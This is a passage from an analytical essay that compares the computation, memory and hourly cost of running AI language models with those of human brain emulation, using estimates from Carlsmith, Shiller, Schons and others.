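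These models also lack many of the brain's abilities. Mistral Large 4 can take images as input, but it does not control a body or watch a continuous scene, and its parameters stay the same while it runs. The compute needed for learning can at least be roughly estimated. Training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter for each token, compared with 2 for running the model, so a model that adjusted all its active parameters after every token would need three times as much compute to run. At 50 tokens a second, that is 1.6×10^13 FLOP/s, still less than one-sixtieth of the functional estimate. This figure covers only the slow kind of learning that developers use in training.

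Recognising objects takes little computation by comparison. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, cites a figure of about 10^10 FLOP for the network ResNet-152 to classify one image. Ten images a second would therefore take about 10^11 FLOP/s, roughly the same as one extra token a second from Mistral Large 4. Human vision does much more than label pictures, and nobody knows how much computation it would take to match all of it. But if the missing abilities explain most of the gap, they must require much more computation than image labelling or ordinary training updates.

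The brain figure could be wrong by enough to remove most of the gap or make it far larger. Carlsmith relies mainly on estimates of how much computation it would take to model the brain's mechanisms in enough detail to reproduce its performance on tasks. His range is 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s, so matching the brain would take between twice and about 19,000 times as much computation per second as Mistral Large 4 uses.

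Carlsmith thought the arguments for lower numbers were stronger than those for higher ones. But he warns that the experts he spoke to may have favoured low estimates more than their field does, which would bias his figure downwards. He gives less weight to estimates scaled up from the retina or the visual cortex, because it is unclear how well those regions represent the rest of the brain. So it would be a mistake to treat an inflated estimate as the default explanation.

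A model of known size that matched people at every kind of task would be better evidence. If it could learn a new job from a few weeks' experience and handle vision and movement as well as language, narrow ability could no longer explain the gap. Developers would then know one amount of computation that was enough, though they still wouldn't know how much the brain computes. For now, the gap shows that a machine can do some skilled work at a small fraction of 10^15 FLOP/s. A human-level system could still need much more computation than today's models. Cotra's expected 10^16 FLOP/s for a transformative model is about 1,900 times the rate of Mistral Large 4 in the example.

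### From hardware to numbers of minds

*Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (Shiller, 2026), a report for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, uses the same figures to estimate how many AI minds the world's computers could run. Shiller counts a system as a digital mind if it shows enough of five outward traits: consistent goals, a stable personality, the ability to act in an environment, the ability to learn, and general intelligence. This definition leaves open whether the system is conscious. He thinks current language models qualify only weakly, mainly because of their design and training rather than a lack of computation.

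One of his two methods uses a simple formula:

number of minds = total FLOP/s of AI chips × share used for digital minds / FLOP/s per mind

In Shiller's moderate scenario, the world's AI chips reach 6.2×10^23 FLOP/s in 2030 and 3.3×10^25 in 2050. He considers scenarios in which 0.001% to 10% of this compute runs minds, and thinks the most likely share is between 0.001% and 0.1%. He takes the compute needed per mind from either an estimate for the brain or the compute needed to run a language model at 100 tokens per second.

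The table uses the moderate scenario with a share of 0.01%. The results for the whole brain and Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, are Shiller's. The other rows use his formula with different amounts of computation per mind.

| What counts as one mind | FLOP/s per mind | Minds in 2030 | Minds in 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole human brain | 10^15 | 62,000 | 3.3 million |
| "Cognitive" part of the brain | 10^14 | 620,000 | 33 million |
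| Llama 3.1 405B, 100 tokens a second | 8.1×10^13 | 760,000 | 40 million |
| Mistral Large 4, 100 tokens a second | 1.04×10^13 | 5.9 million | 310 million |
| Llama 2 7B, 100 tokens a second | 1.4×10^12 | 44 million | 2.3 billion |

The lower brain figure leaves out regions that Shiller considers largely irrelevant to having a mind, such as the cerebellum. He also points out that people born with only one cerebral hemisphere can function normally. He suggests 10^13 or 10^14 FLOP/s for what remains and uses 10^14 in his list of benchmarks.

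That list also gives 8×10^14 FLOP/s for the 405-billion-parameter Llama model, which appears to be an arithmetic error. Shiller says he uses 2 FLOP per parameter, and 2 × 4.05×10^11 × 100 is 8.1×10^13, about a tenth of the listed figure. The higher figure makes a large language model seem to need almost as much computation as a human brain.

The choice of benchmark changes the count by a factor of 700. The choice of hardware scenario matters much less for 2030, where Shiller's highest forecast is about 14 times his lowest. The count also depends on running each model at 100 tokens a second. A person speaks the equivalent of about 3.3 tokens a second, so a model that only had to keep up with speech would need a thirtieth of the computation, and the same chips could run 30 times as many copies.

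The formula gives the number of minds active at the same moment. Shiller expects a virtual friend to be active for about six hours a week, so the hardware for one continuously active friend could serve 28 people if users spread their conversations evenly across the week. His other method, which estimates demand product by product, gives a median of about 5 million digital minds in 2030 and 1.3 billion in 2050. He concludes that a shortage of computing is unlikely to limit their number.

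These counts leave out memory and data movement. Carlsmith's estimates do too, so he warns against using them to decide which particular computers could match a brain. An H100's peak of about 10^15 FLOP/s would be enough for one brain at the functional estimate, or for 190 copies of Mistral Large 4 writing 50 tokens a second each. But at one byte per parameter, a single copy of the model fills 1.05 terabytes, which takes at least 14 H100s with 80 gigabytes of memory each.

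Once the model is loaded, many conversations can share it. At peak arithmetic speed, the 14 chips could serve about 2,700 conversations at 50 tokens a second. But to write one token for one conversation, they must read about 52 gigabytes of active parameters from memory. At 3 terabytes a second per chip, they could do that at most 800 times a second, enough for only 16 conversations if each token required a separate read. Operators therefore process tokens from many conversations together, so that each read serves several of them. This works less well in a sparse model, because different tokens use different experts. Each conversation also needs memory for its own context. The chips can support somewhere between 16 and 2,700 conversations, depending on how well the operator can group them.

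## What the comparisons imply about the cost of each route

The running times below compare the two routes by showing how long the 5×10^26 FLOP used to train Grok 4 would last at each rate. They come from dividing that total by each rate, not from published estimates, and they assume that memory and communication add no time. Mistral Large 4 is included for comparison.

| What runs | FLOP/s | Running time on 5×10^26 FLOP |
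|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 4, writing 50 tokens a second | 5.2×10^12 | 3 million years |
| Brain, functional estimate | 10^15 | 16,000 years |
| Emulation, moderate case, event-driven | 3.2×10^17 | 50 years |
| Emulation, spiking network (level 4) | 10^18 | 16 years |
| Emulation, moderate case, clock-driven | 1.4×10^19 | 1.1 years |
| Emulation, electrophysiology (level 5) | 10^22 | 14 hours |
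| Emulation, metabolome (level 6) | 10^25 | 50 seconds |

On the lowest estimate of the computation emulation requires, the computation that trained one language model would be enough to emulate only about one and a half people for their first 32 years.

Even the emulation rows overstate how long an emulation could run. Language models train almost entirely on a chip's matrix units, which a brain simulation can hardly use, so an emulation would get far fewer useful operations from the same chips in the same time. Comparing chip-hours instead of operations corrects for this. An H100 that trains a model at 40% of its peak speed performs about 4×10^14 FLOP/s, so Grok 4's training was equivalent to roughly 350 million H100-hours. An event-driven emulation that needs 20,000 H100s, mainly for their memory, would use up those hours in two years instead of 16 to 50. The clock-driven version needs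 about 209,000 H100s for its arithmetic alone and would run for ten weeks. If it also needed 9 million chips to handle its memory traffic, it would run for 39 hours.

### The price of an hour

At a rental price of $2 an hour per H100, an emulation running on 20,000 H100s costs $40,000 an hour. The plausible range of 10,000 to 40,000 chips gives $20,000 to $80,000 an hour. The table compares the central figure with three alternatives.

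| Compared with | Calculation | Ratio | Assumption that matters most |
|---|---|---|---|
| A skilled worker at $200 an hour | $40,000 / $200, or a fifth of that if the emulation runs at five times real time | 40 to 200 | The emulation's speed |
| Copies of a large language model | 20,000 chips / 8 to 16 chips per copy | 1,250 to 2,500 | How many users share a copy |
| The price of 2,000 words of generated text | $160,000 / 3 to 9 cents | 2 million to 5 million | The text is as good as the emulation's |

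The whole spread in the first row comes from speed. Five times real time is plausible only if the chips can exchange spikes quickly enough, because updating the neurons takes more than half of the time available at that speed. If the number of chips varies too, the ratio runs from 20 to 400. The wage matters just as much. An emulation at real time costs 800 times as much as someone who earns $50 an hour, but 40 times as much as a specialist who charges $1,000. A faithful emulation would presumably also need sleep, and chips cost the same while they run a sleeping brain. Eight hours of sleep for every 16 hours awake would raise the cost of a waking hour by half.

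The emulation's 20,000 H100s could hold 1,250 to 2,500 copies of a language model that takes 8 to 16 chips, or 200 copies of a future model that needed 100. Counting copies understates how much more work the same hardware could do with a language model, because each copy can serve many people at once. On the earlier estimate that 14 chips running Mistral Large 4 can support between 16 and 2,700 conversations, 20,000 chips could support between 23,000 and 3.9 million.

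The third ratio is the most striking but the least informative, because most of it reflects how cheap generated text is compared with human labour. Two thousand words come to about 3,000 tokens, which cost 3 to 9 cents at $10 to $30 per million. An emulated person who wrote 500 finished words an hour would take four hours and cost $160,000. A real person at $200 an hour would charge $800 for the same document, which is already 9,000 to 27,000 times the price of the generated text. Only the remaining factor of 200, between the real person and the emulated one, is specific to emulation.

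It also assumes that a model's first draft is as good as four hours of human work. If the model wrote 16 times as many tokens because it reasoned first, the ratio would fall to between 110,000 and 330,000. If it worked as an agent and used 7 million tokens, all charged at the full output price, the ratio would be between 760 and 2,300. The emulation would still cost far more than the model, and the ratio would be a few times worse for the emulation than in the comparison with a worker's wage at the real-time end.

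Nobody has yet come close to these projected prices. To supply 3.2×10^17 to 10^18 FLOP/s, 20,000 H100s would have to run at 12 to 37% of their general-purpose peak at 16-bit precision. The 86-billion-neuron simulation by Feng and colleagues reached about 1% of its machine's peak. Simulations with more detailed neurons should do better, because they do more arithmetic for each item the chip reads from memory. But at 1%, the cheapest version would need about 240,000 chips and cost nearly $480,000 an hour.

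The Fudan group's simulation also suggests that emulation would be expensive. It took 65 seconds to compute each second of activity, so simulating an hour of brain time on its 14,012 graphics processors would take about 910,000 processor-hours. Even at $1 an hour for each of those older processors, that would cost about $900,000, for a model with much simpler neurons and no learning.

*A Guide to Brain Emulation Models* (Schons, 2025) roughly estimates that a single digital neuron with its synapses needs 1 to 100 kilobytes of memory and 1 million to 10 million operations per second. At that rate, 86 billion neurons would need 9×10^16 to 9×10^17 operations per second and 86 terabytes to 8.6 petabytes of memory. That much memory would fill about 1,100 to 108,000 H100s, which would cost $2,200 to $215,000 an hour. The central estimate of $40,000 an hour falls within this range, but the range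 is so wide that the estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of ten.

### Costs that come before running

The hourly prices exclude the upfront costs of each route. At $2 an hour, the 350 million H100-hours used to train Grok 4 would cost about $700 million. Developers pay for training once, however many copies of the model they run. If all the copies together generated 10^15 tokens, training would add about 70 cents to the cost of each million tokens.

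One brain scan could similarly supply any number of copies of the same person, but it is far more expensive at today's prices. According to Schons, reconstructing the wiring costs about $100 per neuron for brains with fewer than a million neurons and more than $1,000 per neuron for mice. At $1,000 per neuron, a human brain would cost $86 trillion. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the price has fallen from $16,500 per neuron for the first complete wiring diagram of a worm to about $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae. It would have to fall by several more orders of magnitude before anyone could afford a human scan.

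Copies of a language model can also share more memory than copies of an emulation can. A model's parameters stay fixed while it runs, so thousands of conversations can use the same set. Copies of an emulated person who can learn would start with the same synapses, but each copy's synapses would change with experience, so each copy would need its own computer memory. Since memory determines how many chips an emulation needs, running a second copy would cost about as much as running the first.

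### Why cheap computation does not settle the matter

Training runs have used more computation than a human brain performs in a lifetime, and a single chip at peak speed now reaches the functional estimate of the brain's speed. Brain-scale computation is therefore affordable for the functional route. At $2 an hour for an H100, 10^15 FLOP/s costs $2 an hour at peak speed and $5 at 40% of peak. Even 10^17 FLOP/s, the top of the range that Carlsmith finds plausible, would cost $200 to $500 an hour, comparable to the pay of highly skilled people.

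Memory requirements could raise these prices unless many users shared the same chips. Cotra guessed that a transformative model would have about 3×10^14 parameters and run at 10^16 FLOP/s. At one byte per parameter, the model would fill the memory of 3,750 H100s, which would cost $7,500 an hour. Those chips could perform enough arithmetic to serve 150 to 375 users at once, so with that many users the price for each would be $20 to $50 an hour.

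Carlsmith's figure of 10^15 FLOP/s may not be enough with today's methods. It assumes the right software, in which he includes trained models, and training a model can take far more computation than running it. For example, training the image-recognition network ResNet-152 took about 10^19 FLOP, a billion times what it uses to classify one picture.

The early models that passed the lifetime anchor still fell well short of human ability, but this does not refute the functional estimate. Even if the computation is affordable, the brain's tasks might need more than 10^15 FLOP/s, or 10^15 might be plenty and the training methods inadequate.

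The requirement for emulation has not changed, because it depends on how many synapses a brain has and how much detail each one needs, and training a larger language model affects neither. This is easy to miss when both kinds of estimate appear together. *Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence* (2022), for example, reports Kurzweil's estimates of 10^16 calculations per second for functional equivalence and 10^19 for emulation, then concludes that by his calculations the hardware needed to simulate the brain already exists. That is clearly true of the lower figure, but a cluster the size of Colossus exceeds the higher one only if its matrix units are counted, and neither figure includes memory.

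### What emulation gains from spending on AI

Spending on AI has made the same requirement easier to meet. Brain simulation used to depend on specialised supercomputers. Zanichelli and colleagues describe a shift to graphics processors, one of which can simulate a whole insect nervous system. *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs* (2025) presents a way to build a model's network directly on the processors, without the processors exchanging messages during construction. It estimates that the simulator NEST GPU could handle 3.5×10^13 connections, about 10% of those in the human cortex, after roughly a minute and a half of setup.

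Emulation also benefits from AI software. Newer brain simulators can calculate how each parameter affects the output, so researchers can fit a model to recordings with the same kind of gradual adjustment that trains neural networks. AI programs trace neurons through microscope images, which is a large part of why reconstruction has become cheaper. Even matrix units help a little, since Feng and colleagues use theirs to produce the random numbers from which their program regenerates synapses.

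But the arithmetic speed of AI hardware has grown faster than its memory bandwidth and the bandwidth of connections between chips, which both matter more to emulation. Zanichelli and colleagues report that peak arithmetic speed has roughly tripled every two years, while memory bandwidth has grown 1.6-fold and connection bandwidth 1.4-fold. Over ten years, those rates multiply arithmetic speed by about 240, memory bandwidth by 10 and connection bandwidth by 5. If data movement is the obstacle, a forecast based on growth in FLOP/s would therefore put the first real-time emulation much too early.

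### Emulations as workers and as instruments

These prices are strong evidence that emulations would not compete with AI on cognitive work. The brain evolved under severe physical limits. Its ways of learning had to work with the chemistry of cells, and much of its activity controls a body or serves other purposes that have little to do with abstract thought. An emulation has to reproduce all of this, while AI developers can leave out whatever the task does not require and keep improving the rest.

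Capable AI will probably come before human emulation, because emulation needs a scan that nobody can yet afford and rules for learning that nobody yet knows. AI may then help build emulations, but it would already be doing the work that people might have wanted emulations to do.

Even if AI stalls before it matches people at some important kind of work, people could still do that work for a fortieth to a two-hundredth of the price of an emulation. Emulations would therefore struggle to compete as workers whether AI turns out to be strong or weak. They would be worth $40,000 an hour only where a particular person was irreplaceable or extra speed was extremely valuable.

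Zanichelli and colleagues are more hopeful about emulation, but they assess its feasibility. They estimate that a clock-driven human emulation would need a large cluster, but one within the capabilities of systems like Colossus. The adjustments for matrix units and memory traffic make that estimate look optimistic, though an event-driven emulation could plausibly fit. Even if real-time emulation becomes possible on a large cluster, it could still be a poor way to get work done. Colossus 2, with capacity equal to 1.5 million H100s, could run about 75 emulations if each needed 20,000 H100s.

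They regard data as a more fundamental limit than hardware. A wiring diagram shows which neurons connect but not exactly how each one responds, so researchers also need recordings from living brains. Schons estimates that existing single-cell recordings cover about 80% of the neurons in a larval zebrafish, 2% in a mouse and close to none in a human. Zanichelli and colleagues expect that physical and ethical constraints will probably always prevent such recordings of whole human brains, so modellers would have to infer how neurons behave from their structure and from animal studies. More chips would not provide the missing data. Feng and colleagues had 11.2 million processor cores but left lasting changes in synapses out of their model because there was too little biological evidence to set the parameters.

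An emulation looks much less extravagant as a scientific instrument. Zanichelli and colleagues put the running cost of a magnetic resonance scanner for brain research at around $1,000 an hour, and Schons puts an hour of recorded neural activity at thousands to tens of thousands of dollars. An emulation at $40,000 an hour would be expensive by those standards but not absurd, and many experiments would need only minutes, with ten minutes costing about $6,700. Researchers could observe every neuron, restart from the same state as often as they liked, and change one thing at a time. Zanichelli and colleagues list basic insight and the rapid testing of psychiatric and neurological treatments among the main reasons to build one. A language model could not stand in for the brain under study, so the price of its tokens is irrelevant for those uses. The emulation's value would depend on whether it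 reproduced that brain faithfully.

### What could make emulations cheaper

The most direct way to reduce the cost is to remove synapses. If a program could drop the weakest 90% without changing the brain's behaviour, the memory needed would fall from 3.5 petabytes to 0.35, which fits on about 4,400 H100s and costs $8,800 an hour. That is still 44 times the wage of a worker paid $200 an hour. Removing more would soon stop helping, because the neurons in the moderate case must be updated at every time step however few synapses they have. The arithmetic for those updates alone would occupy about 2,200 H100s at peak speed, at $4,500 an hour.

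Simpler neurons would remove that floor, since the point neurons in the simpler case need less than a tenth of the arithmetic, or about 200 H100s. But the remaining 10% of synapses would still fill the memory of 4,400 chips, so the price would stay at $8,800. To match the worker's wage while running in real time, an emulation would have to fit on 100 H100s. Their combined 8 terabytes of memory would provide less than half a bit for each of the brain's original 1.7×10^14 synapses. Matching the wage would therefore take much cheaper memory or a model that doesn't store the brain synapse by synapse.

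Better software can help in the meantime. Feng and colleagues report that their way of sending spikes made the whole program 59 to 262% faster than standard methods. They also cut memory use to 65% of the baseline by having each processor keep index entries only for neurons with targets there. This indexing method should also work for a measured wiring diagram, provided that most connections between distant regions are similarly sparse. Regenerating synapses from a formula cut memory use to 22%, but that does not help with measured wiring.

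Distillation could save far more. It trains a small network, the student, to reproduce the outputs of a larger one, the teacher, which here would be a working emulation. Carlsmith's functional estimate is 320 to 1,000 times lower than the event-driven requirement of 3.2×10^17 to 10^18 FLOP/s, which suggests there may be room for a large reduction. But his figure is for performing the brain's tasks, and a student that had to preserve one person's memories and character might need more.

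How well distillation would work depends on what data the student can learn from. If the brain divides neatly into regions, developers could train one student per region to match the spikes that leave it. A brain that fires 86 billion spikes a second would supply a great deal of training data quickly. If the student could learn only from behaviour, data would be very expensive. An emulated person who talked nonstop would produce about 12,000 tokens an hour, at $3.33 per token. At that price, producing as many tokens as GPT-3 was trained on would cost $1 trillion. Developers would therefore have to start with a model that could already write, and use the emulation only to make that model resemble one person.

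Imitating someone's next few seconds is probably much easier than imitating how their beliefs and memories would change over years. The student might need examples that span years to learn those changes. Each year of the emulation's experience would cost about $350 million at real time, or $70 million at five times real time, which would still take ten weeks. Producing this training data would also mean putting an emulated person through those years, which would be a serious moral problem if emulations can have experiences.

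Distillation makes the two routes harder to distinguish, because the more computation it saves, the less reason there is to call the result an emulation. A student that matches only a person's behaviour is a simulation under Sandberg and Bostrom's definition, however faithful its teacher was. Like the model trained on a diary, it could be wrong about anything its training examples did not reveal. A student made of separately distilled regions would preserve more of the original's causal structure, but none below the level of the regions.

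The gap could also narrow if AI becomes more expensive to use. Models already use many tokens for reasoning, and harder work may need more. But at $20 per million tokens, an AI system would have to generate 2 billion tokens to match the cost of one hour of an emulation's work. Generating that many in an hour would take about 11,000 copies of a model, each writing 50 tokens a second. Coding agents that use several million tokens on one task are still hundreds of times below that level.

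### What could make them more expensive

Every figure so far assumes that the moderate case has enough biological detail, and it may not. Schons's working definition of a biologically faithful emulation, which he calls a lower bar, includes non-neural cells, interacting systems of chemical modulators, and the full growth and pruning of connections between neurons. The model that costs $40,000 an hour allows for lasting changes in synapses, but not for non-neural cells or modulators. Zanichelli and colleagues point out that hundreds of signalling peptides could act on neurons in different combinations, and that their contribution to the brain's processing is poorly understood.

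The number of synapses is also uncertain. The 10% figure in *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks* implies about 3.5×10^14 connections in the human cortex alone, twice what the moderate case assumes for the whole brain. Zanichelli and colleagues cite a range that goes up to 10^15 synapses, which would require nearly six times as many chips for memory as the moderate case.

The next table shows what these possibilities would cost at $2 per H100-hour. The last three rows include only the cost of arithmetic done on general-purpose units at peak speed and 16-bit precision, so the true costs would be higher.

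| Requirement | H100s | Price per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Event-driven moderate case, central estimate | 20,000 | $40,000 |
| The same with 10^15 synapses and no pruning | 260,000 | $520,000 |
| Neurons with 500 compartments instead of five | 220,000 | $450,000 |
| Electrophysiology at 10^22 FLOP/s | 75 million | $150 million |
| Metabolome at 10^25 FLOP/s | 75 billion | $150 billion |

An emulation at 10^22 FLOP/s would need as much computing power as 50 data centres the size of Colossus 2, and one at 10^25 FLOP/s would be infeasible on any hardware like today's. Event-driven methods could not save as much computation at these levels, because currents and chemical concentrations change continuously whether or not a neuron fires.

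Experiments on small animals could show which of these rows is closest to the truth. Zanichelli and colleagues recommend that researchers collect activity, wiring and molecular data from the same individual worms, zebrafish larvae and fruit flies, then find out which details a model needs to predict how the animal's brain behaves. If point neurons and simple synapses were enough for a fly, that would be some evidence for the rows that require less computing, although a human brain might still depend on processes that a fly's does not. If a fly model failed without its peptides or its glia, estimates of the computing needed for a human emulation would have to include them as well.
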